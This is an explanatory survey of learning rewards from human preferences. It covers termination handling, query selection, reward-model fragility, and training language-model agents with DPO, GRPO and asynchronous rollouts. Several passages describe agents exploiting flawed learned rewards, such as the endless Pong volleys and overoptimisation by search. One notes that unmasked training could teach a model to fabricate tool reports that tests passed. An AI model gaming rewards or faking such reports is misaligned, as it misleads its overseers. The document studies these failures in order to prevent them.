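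The method assumes that people also assign a value of 0 to the time after an episode ends. Someone might instead prefer an early finish because the robot could then do another job. From this preference, the program would infer a larger penalty for each step of the current task. Knox and colleagues call their solution imperfect for this reason.

Other researchers have chosen the constant less openly, by shifting rewards so that they average zero, limiting their range or penalising large values. Each method arbitrarily picks one of the many rewards that fit the answers equally well. If every step in the corridor has the same reward, shifting the average to zero makes every step worth 0, and the robot has no reason to reach the goal. The shift was harmless for Christiano and colleagues because their agents couldn't end an episode early.

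Kostrikov and colleagues also used an absorbing state, but they let the discriminator learn its reward, $r_{\text{abs}}$. The last step of an episode then has the return

$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}}{1 - \gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the absorbing state earns 0.1 per step, finishing is worth an extra 9.9, which can outweigh the gain from wandering. In practice, the researchers trained on transitions within the absorbing state because calculating the sum of future rewards directly was much less stable. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block, using 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The agent failed completely with the always-positive reward and no special treatment of endings, but quickly learned to imitate people when the reward for the absorbing state was learned.

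This adds work for the programmer and the learner. The environment needs extra software to represent the absorbing state, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that an on-policy version needed more experience than GAIL. The paper also notes that some tasks have several possible endings, not all of them successes. Since every ending leads to the same absorbing state, its reward can't distinguish them. The method also doesn't hide the endings, so the agent can still use them as clues to the task.

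A fixed horizon deals with both the constant and the clues, because no behaviour can make an episode longer or shorter. But it slows training, because the episode continues even after a robot has fallen over, when the remaining steps teach it little. Researchers must also decide what the agent experiences after it succeeds or fails, and Knox and colleagues ask them to explain how that decision affects which policies are best.

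The imitation library's developers recommend fixed horizons for evaluation, and a sister project provides fixed-horizon versions of common robot tasks. As of June 2026, according to its documentation, the library stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL, or the method of Christiano and colleagues, on episodes of varying length. Users can turn this check off. The developers accept that doing so may be reasonable when the ending reveals only a small part of the task, as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over. They ask researchers who do this to disclose it prominently.

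## Which trajectories should people be shown as the agent learns?

People can only judge what an agent has already done, and its behaviour changes as it learns. A half-trained agent visits different states from an untrained one, so a reward model fitted to clips of the untrained agent has to extrapolate to much of what the half-trained agent does. The resulting errors would matter less if the agent came across them at random, but training steers it towards whatever the model scores highly. Suppose nobody has judged ten kinds of step, each with a true reward of 0, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 1.5, and an agent that maximises predicted reward will tend to find that step and repeat it.

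If people then compare clips of the new behaviour, they will rate it poorly, and their comparisons can correct the model's mistake, which would otherwise remain.

### Endless volleys in Pong

In one version of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had a program answer all the comparisons at the beginning of training, when the agent was still a novice. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

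The likely reason is that a beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips would show very few points being won. A model can fit comparisons of such clips well by learning only that losing a point is bad. If the reward is -1 for losing a point and 0 for winning one, an endless volley earns the highest possible total. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

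### When to ask

Asking throughout training still leaves open how to spread the questions. With too few at the start, the agent learns from a nearly random reward. With too few later, the model can't keep up with the agent. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons for their simulated robots from an untrained policy. On Atari, they collected the first 500 that way and trained the reward model on them before the agent began to learn, to make it less likely that the agent would settle irreversibly into a bad policy. After $T$ frames of training, they asked questions at a rate proportional to

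$$\frac{c}{T + c}$$

where $c$ is 5 million frames on Atari and 2 million on the robots. On Atari, the rate halves after 5 million frames and falls to a tenth after 45 million. About half of the questions asked during the first 50 million frames therefore come in the first 12 million. The limit of 3,000 stored answers on Atari served the same purpose, since it kept new answers from being swamped by old ones.

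Real contractors didn't keep to the schedule. They answered at an uneven rate, which can concentrate the answers on whatever the agent was doing when someone was working. Christiano and colleagues list this as one possible reason human answers were often less useful than simulated ones on Atari. They also blame one contractor's departure from the schedule for the hopping robot's irregular progress.

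The first questions have a problem of their own, because an untrained robot mostly twitches and there is little to choose between two clips of twitching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore before anyone judged it. During this phase it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states,

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those it has already stored. The farther the agent gets from its past experience, the more it earns. By the time people see the first clips, the agent has produced a variety of coherent movements for them to compare.

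### Updating the rewards of old trajectories

Old transitions in a replay buffer are harder to reuse when the reward is learned, because each one stores the reward that the model predicted when the agent acted, and the model has changed since. Suppose an early model gave the corridor robot 0.5 for a step to the left and the current model gives −1. If half the stored copies of this step have the old reward and half have the new one, the robot learns from an average of −0.25, which neither model predicted.

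Lee and colleagues solve this by recalculating the reward of every transition in the buffer each time they update the reward model. This takes some computation but no human time, and it makes all past experience usable under the latest reward. Their agent outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, and later methods often build on their approach.

Relabelling doesn't add any human judgements, so if the reward model overrates a kind of step that nobody has compared, every step of that kind in the buffer gets an inflated reward.

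### Which pairs to ask about

The simplest method is to pick pairs of trajectory segments at random. Christiano and colleagues tried to improve on this with the three networks they had trained to predict the reward. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each network predict which segment in each pair a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

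Lee and colleagues also tried a third rule, which chooses the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to an even split. The two rules can look alike but treat a real tie differently:

| Predicted chance that the first segment wins | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% | 33 points |

For both pairs, the networks' average prediction is that a person is equally likely to prefer either segment. In the first pair, every network rates the segments as equally good, so the networks will learn little from an answer. In the second, at least two of the networks must be wrong, and an answer helps to show which. A rule based on disagreement therefore picks the second pair, while a rule based on the average prediction ranks the two pairs equally.

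Even so, Christiano and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement made the agent worse on some tasks than selecting at random. They called their rule a crude approximation. Ideally, one would choose the question whose answer is expected to improve the agent most, but this requires predicting how the agent will change after each possible answer. Lee and colleagues note that nobody can calculate this exactly.

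A later explanation is that a question can be informative about the reward but useless to the agent. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran PEBBLE on a simple task in which an agent has to cross a square as quickly as possible. They plotted the segments each rule selected against the places the current policy visits, and found that both random selection and selection by disagreement often chose segments from places where the agent no longer went. In the corridor, this would be like asking about cell 0 after the robot has learned to go right. The answer would make the reward model more accurate overall, but it wouldn't help the robot decide what to do in cells 2 and 3.

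Hu and colleagues' remedy is to choose pairs only from the most recent trajectories. In existing software, this can be as simple as shrinking the store from which the program draws the pairs. This rule led to much faster learning on the square. The learned reward discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward, which penalised every step vaguely. Hu and colleagues also changed each of the agent's updates to mix transitions from the whole replay buffer with some from recent play, on which people have just given their opinion.

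Hu and colleagues found that agents performed worse on simulated walking tasks when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole buffer instead of only from recent clips. They were testing the concern that recent clips are too narrow, and that a few questions about other places would help the agent discover better behaviour.

This can't fully explain the 2017 results, though. Christiano and colleagues drew their candidate pairs from the agent's recent play, which excluded behavior it had long abandoned, yet selecting pairs by disagreement still hurt performance on some tasks. Perhaps the networks' predictions differ most on very unusual clips, which are rare even in recent play.

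### Going where the reward is uncertain

Instead of choosing among the clips it happens to have, a program can send the agent to produce more useful ones. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several reward models, several models of the environment and several value estimates, and measure how much the members of each group disagree. At each step, the agent imagines many possible trajectories of $H$ steps and looks for the one with the highest value of

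$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r u^{r}_t + \lambda_d u^{d}_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\hat Q_H + \lambda_q u^{Q}_H\big)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat Q_H$ is the estimated value of what comes after the imagined trajectory, and each $u$ measures uncertainty about the reward, the environment or the value. The $\lambda$ terms set how much the agent favors uncertainty. The agent takes the first action of the best trajectory and then plans again.

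The agent thus seeks out places that the reward model may be overrating, while people can still correct it. Once the comparisons run out, the agent stops planning this way and follows an ordinary learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 to 10,000 comparisons depending on the task. A program answered them all using the true reward. The table gives the success rate averaged over the whole of training, so it rewards fast learning as well as a good final result:

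| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| UBP2 without its rule for choosing pairs | 69.3% |
| The same planner with no uncertainty terms and no rule for choosing pairs | 62.6% |
| Meta-Reward-Net, an earlier method without a model of the environment | 61.6% |
| RUNE, another earlier method without one | 60.8% |

The rule for choosing pairs accounts for a good part of the gain, but it is odd. For each pair, the program averages the reward models' estimates of the chance that the first segment wins, then adds the standard deviation of those estimates. The disputed pair in the earlier table would score 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83. A pair for which every model gives the first segment a 95% chance would score 0.95 and be chosen ahead of it, although its answer is nearly certain. Nabail and colleagues describe the rule as favouring segments with high predicted reward, but the chance of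 winning depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed predicted rewards, so a poor segment paired with a much worse one can score just as high.

UBP2 also ranks pairs from the entire replay buffer, which Hu and colleagues found wasteful. The two results may be compatible, because an agent that deliberately visits uncertain places is more likely to return to the ones it asks people about. The experiments don't show whether this is so, since Nabail and colleagues compared their rule with selection by disagreement and by even split, but not with selection from recent clips. Selection by even split did worst, averaging 0.1% success on one door-opening task.

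Some of the other parts made little difference. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward still left the average at 75.5%, while removing the one for uncertainty about the environment lowered it to 69.8%. These tests used five training runs per task, and the full version wasn't the best on every task. The method also depends on a good model of the environment. When the agent had to learn to run using camera images as input, methods without such a model did better.

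### Borrowing answers from other tasks

All these methods start from scratch on each new task. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that many of people's preferences stay the same across tasks. Whether a robot arm is opening a door or closing a drawer, people like it to approach directly, move smoothly and keep a firm hold. Its method therefore collects human answers on some tasks and uses them to label clips of another.

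For each source task, graduate students and staff gave 100 comparisons. The program trains one network to summarise each trajectory as a short list of numbers, and a second to represent how the two trajectories in a pair differ. Both networks learn from all the source tasks at once, so that pairs with a similar contrast, such as a direct approach versus a hesitant one, get similar representations whichever task they come from. A reward model learns from the same summaries.

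On the new task, the agent starts with this reward model and produces its own trajectories. The program pairs them up, matches each new pair to the source pairs that play a similar role, and takes a weighted vote of people's preferences on those source pairs. Suppose a new pair matches three source pairs with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and people preferred the first trajectory in the pairs weighted 0.6 and 0.3 but the second trajectory in the pair weighted 0.1. The vote is 0.9 to 0.1 for the first trajectory, so the program records that answer with a confidence of 0.9.

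The program reduces the confidence if the new pair looks unlike anything in the source tasks. The network that represents differences also reconstructs them, and its reconstructions are poor for unfamiliar differences. If the reconstruction error is twice the usual size, the program multiplies the confidence by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, which lowers it to 0.12. Early in training, the program also draws mostly on familiar pairs and gradually adds less familiar ones.

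PrefO2O can label the agent's latest behaviour as often as it likes, so it doesn't run out of answers as the agent changes. On eight simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues report that it did as well as or better than an agent trained on comparisons made with the new task's true reward. When the source tasks used a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. They also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm, alongside policies from PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions:

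| Task on the real robot | PrefO2O | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking one cube on another | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Picking up an object and placing it in a container | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ten trials per task give only a rough idea of each success rate, but the gap is large on both tasks.

The answers for the new task are borrowed from people who judged only the source tasks. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of these answers against a program that used the true reward, so it isn't known how often a person would have agreed with them. They acknowledge that if success depends on something that never came up in the source tasks, the votes can't reflect it. An agent that had found a new way to exploit the reward model would get labels from people who had never seen the trick. The lower confidence for unfamiliar pairs limits the damage, but only by ignoring the pairs where a person's opinion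 would help most.

### Training a fresh agent on the finished reward

An agent can behave well at the end of training even if the final reward model is poor, because it learned from a series of changing models and its success may depend on having trained on each one at the right time. A stricter test is to freeze the final reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that the new agent often does much worse than the original.

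They used a simulated two-legged running robot and a program that answered comparisons according to the true reward, with errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. They varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. Training the original agent for longer improved its performance but made the new agents worse.

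The reason may lie in the segments people compared. When the original agent trained for 8 million steps between rounds of questions, it improved so much from one round to the next that nearly all the judged segments showed good running. With 1 million steps, the segments ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues think that the reward model in the 8-million-step case learned to tell good running from very good running, but learned little about how to score a beginner. A new agent needs that guidance from its first step, though the original agent no longer did.

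This complicates the advice to ask only about recent clips. Those questions help the agent that is learning now, but how much they help a later agent depends on whether the stored answers cover every stage of learning. If people answer often enough to see the agent at each level of skill, and the program keeps their early answers, the dataset should include the agent's early, clumsy behaviour too. A reward model that learns only from the last few thousand answers, as on Atari in 2017, may lose what it learned about that behaviour.

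McKinney and colleagues found a second cause in a small world of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent soon learned to stay there, so few comparisons covered the outer room. A single reward network sometimes gave states in the outer room a higher reward than any in the inner room. Some new agents went to those states and got almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

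Averaging helps because networks tend to make different mistakes where they have no data. In the example of ten unjudged steps, averaging five networks with independent errors would reduce the highest prediction from about 1.5 to about 0.7. Real networks trained on overlapping data share some errors, so the benefit is usually smaller. The number of networks hardly affected the original agent, so nobody would have noticed the problem without retraining.

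The results come from two simple environments with simulated answers, and longer training did not have the same effect in the two-room world. McKinney and colleagues therefore don't claim that the same remedies work at a larger scale. They concede that someone who only needs a policy for the training environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. The test matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent.

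### Measuring agreement with a person's choices

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and on a task with no known reward someone still has to judge the result. A cheaper check is to take pairs of trajectories that a person has compared, calculate each trajectory's return under the reward in question, and count how often the higher return belongs to the trajectory the person preferred. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* does this with a standard statistic for comparing rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

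$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person does. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If a person has a preference in each of ten pairs, and the reward ranks seven in the same order, two in the opposite order and one as a tie, the coefficient is $5/\sqrt{10 \times 9} \approx 0.53$.

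*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people who write rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, adjusted eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of clips, and each participant saw 15 of these pairs. After every change, all participants saw the return of each trajectory under their current weights, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

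Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time if not. Participants who had seen it also reported a 30% lower workload, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group. The difference in landings is barely statistically significant and is based on very few people. The group that had not seen the coefficient had five participants and a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what would result if one of their five rewards always worked and the other four never did.

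A high coefficient shows only that the reward agrees with the person on the pairs in the set. A reward for Pong that penalizes losing points but ignores winning them could have a coefficient close to 1 on clips of a beginner. To detect the flaw that causes the endless volleys, the set would have to include clips in which the agent scores. The coefficient also depends only on the order of returns, so adding a potential to the reward doesn't change the coefficient for complete runs with the same start and end.

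Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training loss for reward models, called Soft-TAC. It replaces the count of agreements with a smooth curve that flattens out when the two returns are far apart. When the model is badly wrong about a pair, the usual cross-entropy loss makes a large correction, but Soft-TAC makes almost none, so careless answers affect the model less. On the lunar lander, with the same 148 human comparisons, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where a program labeled the faster of two laps as preferred, lap times averaged 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with cross-entropy.

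Those tests used fixed sets of comparisons. When people keep comparing trajectories as the agent learns, their latest answers may be meant to correct the reward model's confident mistakes. Suppose the model scores a trajectory with a new trick 5 points above another, but a person prefers the other. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that score difference is over 99% of its maximum, while the gradient of Soft-TAC, at a sensitivity of 1, is only about 0.02% of its maximum.

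## What is a trajectory when the agent is a language model?

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one and adds it to the text. This makes it a policy like the corridor robot's, but it is less obvious what counts as one of its steps. Researchers describe the same model in three ways:

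| | Answer view | Token view | Turn view |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the text so far | The conversation so far, and the condition of the user, files and tools |
| Step | A whole answer | One token | One message or tool call, and the reply to it |
| End | After the answer | A special end-of-text token | A final answer, or a limit on turns, tokens or time |
| Source of randomness | The model's sampling | The model's sampling | The model's sampling and the environment's replies |

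The answer view is a *contextual bandit*, a task in which every episode lasts one step. The token view is a Markov decision process with a very simple environment. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the next state as the old text with the new token added to the end. They also point out that the usual way of training on human feedback mixes the two views. The reward model scores the whole answer as one action, but PPO learns token by token and receives that score only on the last token.

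The turn view is the closest to a robot in a room. *PEARL* (2026), on a training system unrelated to the robot-arm method of the same name, writes the prompt for the second turn as

$$p_1 = p_0 \oplus r_0 \oplus o_0$$

where $p_0$ is the first prompt, $r_0$ is the model's response, $o_0$ is what the environment returned and $\oplus$ joins them together. The model acts on this growing text. It can't see the contents of a file it hasn't opened, so the text is a history of observations and not the full state.

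### A 200-token answer and a 40-turn task

Suppose a question has 50 tokens and the model's answer has 200, including the end-of-text token. In the answer view, the trajectory is one state and one action. In the token view, it has 200 actions, and the state grows from 50 tokens to 250. In both views, the answer's probability is the product of the 200 token probabilities. If each is 0.8, the product is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

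With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 200-token answers, so no program can score them all and pick the best. Choosing one token at a time makes the problem manageable. Knox and colleagues therefore treat choosing each token as a sub-problem of choosing an answer, since nothing outside the model responds until the answer is complete.

Suppose a coding agent gets 1,000 tokens of instructions to fix a bug. It writes 150 tokens in each of 40 turns. Each of the first 39 turns ends in a tool call, such as opening a file or running a test, which returns 1,000 tokens. The last turn is the final answer. The finished record has 46,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 6,000.

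This run has 40 steps in the turn view and 6,000 in the token view. In the token view, the next state is no longer always the old text plus one token, because at 39 points the environment adds 1,000 tokens that the model didn't choose. The answer view doesn't fit the whole run, because the model wrote its second message after reading the reply to the first.

The run ends when the agent gives its final answer or reaches a limit. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on training coding agents, caps each trajectory at 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, and each response at 32,768 tokens. *Li²SAO* (2026) allows 300 turns and an hour, with a context window of 128,000 tokens. Its software compresses the earlier conversation to stay within that window, so the text the model acts on is no longer the complete record. If training gives a run no reward because it hit a limit, the limit acts as a termination, and the agent's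 input needs to include how much of that limit is left.

A program can also apply the answer view to each message in a conversation separately. Knox and colleagues note that the makers of early chat models did this, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Suppose a user's request is vague. Guessing what they meant earns a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while asking a question earns 0 now and 3 after the user replies. With a discount factor of 0, the model should guess, because the later reward doesn't count.

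Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained, but they also offer an interpretation of the learned score that makes the choice harmless without changing the program. If people judge each message by regret, they will prefer the question, because guessing gives up 2. The learned score is then an advantage, which already includes the later consequences, so the model can maximise it one message at a time.

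### When do regret and partial return agree?

The regret and partial return models predict the same preference between two trajectories if the trajectories start in the same state, have deterministic transitions, and end in terminal states. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet all three conditions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that most training of language models on human feedback concerns single-step decisions, for which the preference models don't differ.

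Tool use violates the second condition. Suppose two agents send the same sensible search query. One gets the page it needs, completes the task and receives a reward of 2. The other's search times out, so it fails the task and receives a reward of 0. Partial return predicts that 88% of people will prefer the successful run, while regret predicts an even split because both agents made the same good decision.

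The other two conditions can also fail. A live website may change between two runs, so they start in different states, and a run that hits a token limit may stop with useful work left to do.

### Direct preference optimisation in the token view

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its 2023 derivation used the answer view. The model should earn a high reward while staying close to a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this training. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away, the best policy satisfies

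$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the same method in the token view. There, each token's score is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

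where the values take the penalty into account. The right-hand side is the reward with a potential added, the potential being the state's value. Over a complete answer the values telescope, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt, which both answers share. The probability that a person prefers answer $\tau^1$ to answer $\tau^2$ is therefore

$$P[\tau^1 \succ \tau^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\tau^1) - S(\tau^2))}}, \qquad S(\tau) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

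This is the formula of contrastive preference learning, except that it measures each probability against the reference model.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and two 200-token answers, if training has made each token of the preferred answer 1% more probable and each token of the rejected one 1% less probable, the scores are about 0.2 and −0.2, and the predicted preference is 60%. The prediction would be the same if the only change were that one token in the rejected answer had become about 55 times less probable. A single comparison therefore doesn't determine whether the rejected answer is slightly worse in style throughout or contains one wrong number.

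Many comparisons of whole responses might teach a model which words matter. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then took a correct summary and inserted two errors, a salary of "250k" and a "management position". The token scores changed noticeably at both errors and barely elsewhere. This suggests that the model had learned which words matter from judgements of whole summaries, but the evidence is a few examples, and they call for a larger study.

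They also searched for the answers to which the trained model assigned the highest probability, which in theory is a search for high learned reward. Keeping the five most promising partial answers at each step, instead of one, raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 rated above the dataset's preferred summary by 10 to 15 percentage points. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, so an agent can overexploit a learned reward by searching as well as by training.

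DPO can also make the preferred answers less probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so training can lower both scores while widening the gap. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, averaged over the reference model's own choices, must fall whenever the policy moves away from the reference. For example, if the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the average falls from 0 to −0.22. People often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers are typical of its output and their probability tends to fall too.

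When an agent uses tools, the environment's unknown probabilities cancel from the ratio between the model and its reference, so a program can still calculate $S(\tau)$. But the values no longer telescope exactly, because the state that follows a tool call may be better or worse than expected. If people judge by outcomes, DPO then gives the model credit for luck. This is why Assmus and colleagues say that DPO extends only to tasks with deterministic transitions. Contrastive preference learning avoids the problem by assuming that people judge by regret, which doesn't depend on luck.

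### Scoring a group of rollouts

Much recent training needs no comparisons, because a program can check whether the final answer to a math problem is correct or whether the agent's code passes its tests. NVIDIA calls such a program a *verifier* and says its score typically runs from 0 to 1.

According to Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, the most widely used algorithm for training language models this way is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. It produces several rollouts from the same prompt, typically 8 to 16, and measures each against the group:

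$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. Using the group's average as the baseline replaces the value network, but it requires running the same task eight times.

If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 43% of the time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes discarding such groups and generating extra rollouts to fill the batch.

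Every token in a trajectory shares the same advantage, so training on a successful run makes the agent's mistakes in that run more likely, along with the steps that corrected them. Similarly, a single comparison between two robot trajectories rewards a stumble in the preferred one along with the recovery.

The program must exclude text the model didn't write when it computes the policy gradient. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes recording each trajectory token by token and marking which tokens came from the agent. In the 40-turn task, only the agent's 6,000 tokens, 13% of the record, would contribute to the gradient. The other tokens came from the environment, and the environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient. Without this *masking*, a successful run would also train the model to write the tool's output, such as a report that all tests had passed.

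### The slowest run in the batch

If every rollout must finish before the next update, a few long ones can leave most of the hardware idle. Suppose 64 machines each run one task, and 63 finish in 10 minutes while the last takes 100. The machines are busy only 11% of the time. Adding machines wouldn't shorten the longest rollout, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Qin and colleagues measured three large training jobs at Moonshot AI and found that rollouts took 63%, 84% and 87% of the time. Responses ranged from a few hundred to 96,000 tokens, and in one job nearly half of the rollout time went to finishing the last few very long responses. *PEARL* reports that rollouts took 81.8% of the training time for a coding agent, even though they had four times as many graphics processors (GPUs) as the rest of training.

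Tools also add delays. *BunshinRL* (2026) points out that a long test suite can hold up the whole batch even if the model generates text instantly. Among other remedies, it reuses stored results when a rollout repeats the same sequence of tool calls from the same starting files. *MCP-Universe RL* runs many trajectories at once, so the GPU can generate text for one while another waits for a tool. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that set-up and the agent's actions take up most of the rollout time in lightweight containers, while more strongly isolated environments take longer to start.

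Updating the policy can take longer than generating the rollouts, as it did in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026). The agent's outputs were short, and the software turned each trajectory into one training sample per step. If each sample repeats all the text before it, the 40-turn task becomes about 943,000 tokens of training data instead of 46,000. The remedy was to train on only some of the rollouts, chosen so that their rewards differed as much as possible.

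Qin and colleagues built Seer, a system that speeds up rollouts while still generating every one from the current policy. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so Seer uses an early response to predict which prompts will have long responses and starts those first. It also splits responses into chunks that it can move between machines. To generate text faster, it drafts the next few tokens from other responses to the same prompt, and the model checks them all at once. On 256 GPUs, Seer produced rollouts 44% to 104% faster than an optimised synchronous system.

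### Generation that runs ahead of training

The alternative is to keep training while long rollouts continue. The simplest version is to start more rollouts than needed and drop the slowest. This favours short answers, and *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it discards the long chains of reasoning the model could learn most from.

A *partial rollout* pauses when new weights arrive and resumes with the updated model, so the final trajectory comes from several policies. *K2-Horizon* describes switching at the end of the current model call while keeping the agent's files, tool sessions and simulated user unchanged. The new model also has to reprocess the text so far, because the stored calculations came from the old weights. Hu and colleagues object to both the extra computation and the mixture of policies.

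Hu and colleagues' system, DORA, finishes each trajectory with the same model weights it started with. Several versions of the model run side by side, and machines move to the newer versions as the old runs finish. They report up to 2.12 times the overall speed of synchronous training on public benchmarks. They also used DORA at the Chinese company Meituan to train a model with about 500 billion parameters, where rollouts ran up to 6.2 times faster. But DORA limits how many versions can be active, and the oldest must finish before a new one can join, so a long enough run can still delay training.

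In all these systems, some data are *stale*, meaning an older version of the policy generated them. Suppose the weights change after every five turns of the 40-turn task, and the agent switches to the new weights each time. When the run ends, its first five turns are eight versions old and its last five are one version old. With a limit of five versions, the first 15 turns are too old.

*K2-Horizon* describes dropping a trajectory if even one token is over the limit, so training would use none of this run. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a looser rule, which keeps a trajectory if a large enough share of its tokens is fresh and masks the rest. Here 62.5% of the model's tokens are fresh, so with a threshold of 50%, training would use the last 25 turns.

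Either rule can bias the data against hard tasks. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the agent works from the lag that builds up while a finished trajectory waits for the trainer. Long runs on difficult problems have more of the first kind, so ranking trajectories by total lag may reject these runs too often. The paper's method counts waiting time in full but discounts the lag from generation according to how much the policy has drifted on the early text.

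The trainer applies a separate importance ratio to each remaining token, as PPO does. *Arctic-SWE* caps this ratio at 2. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) argues that corrections to single tokens can miss drift over the whole trajectory, and adds a trajectory-level limit. It also drops GRPO's groups, in which a finished rollout normally has to wait for the others from its prompt before it can be scored. *FlashREINFORCE* uses one rollout per prompt, so eight rollouts cover eight tasks.

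Developers disagree about how staleness affects performance. Qin and colleagues say that it can reduce a model's final performance and that many practitioners prefer synchronous training for this reason. Hu and colleagues report no such loss in DORA, and *Part II* (2025), on the ROLL Flash system, also claims faster rollouts without worse performance. Each team was testing its own system, and the effect may depend on how stale the data are.

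### Comparing complete trajectories in training

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, training on human preferences did not yet widely include multi-turn interactions. Rafailov and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that DPO on complete trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore. Several groups have since trained agents on comparisons of trajectories, although this doesn't show that the practice is widespread.

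*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole tool-using trajectories, but describes the result as coarse supervision. *TriPhysBench* (2026) uses DPO on complete trajectories. It counts only the tokens the model wrote and adjusts for how many there are, since a sum over 6,000 tokens would otherwise outweigh a sum over 200. A rule, rather than human judges, labels the trajectories by their final answers. Because a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, the preferred trajectory must also have retrieved the right reference value.

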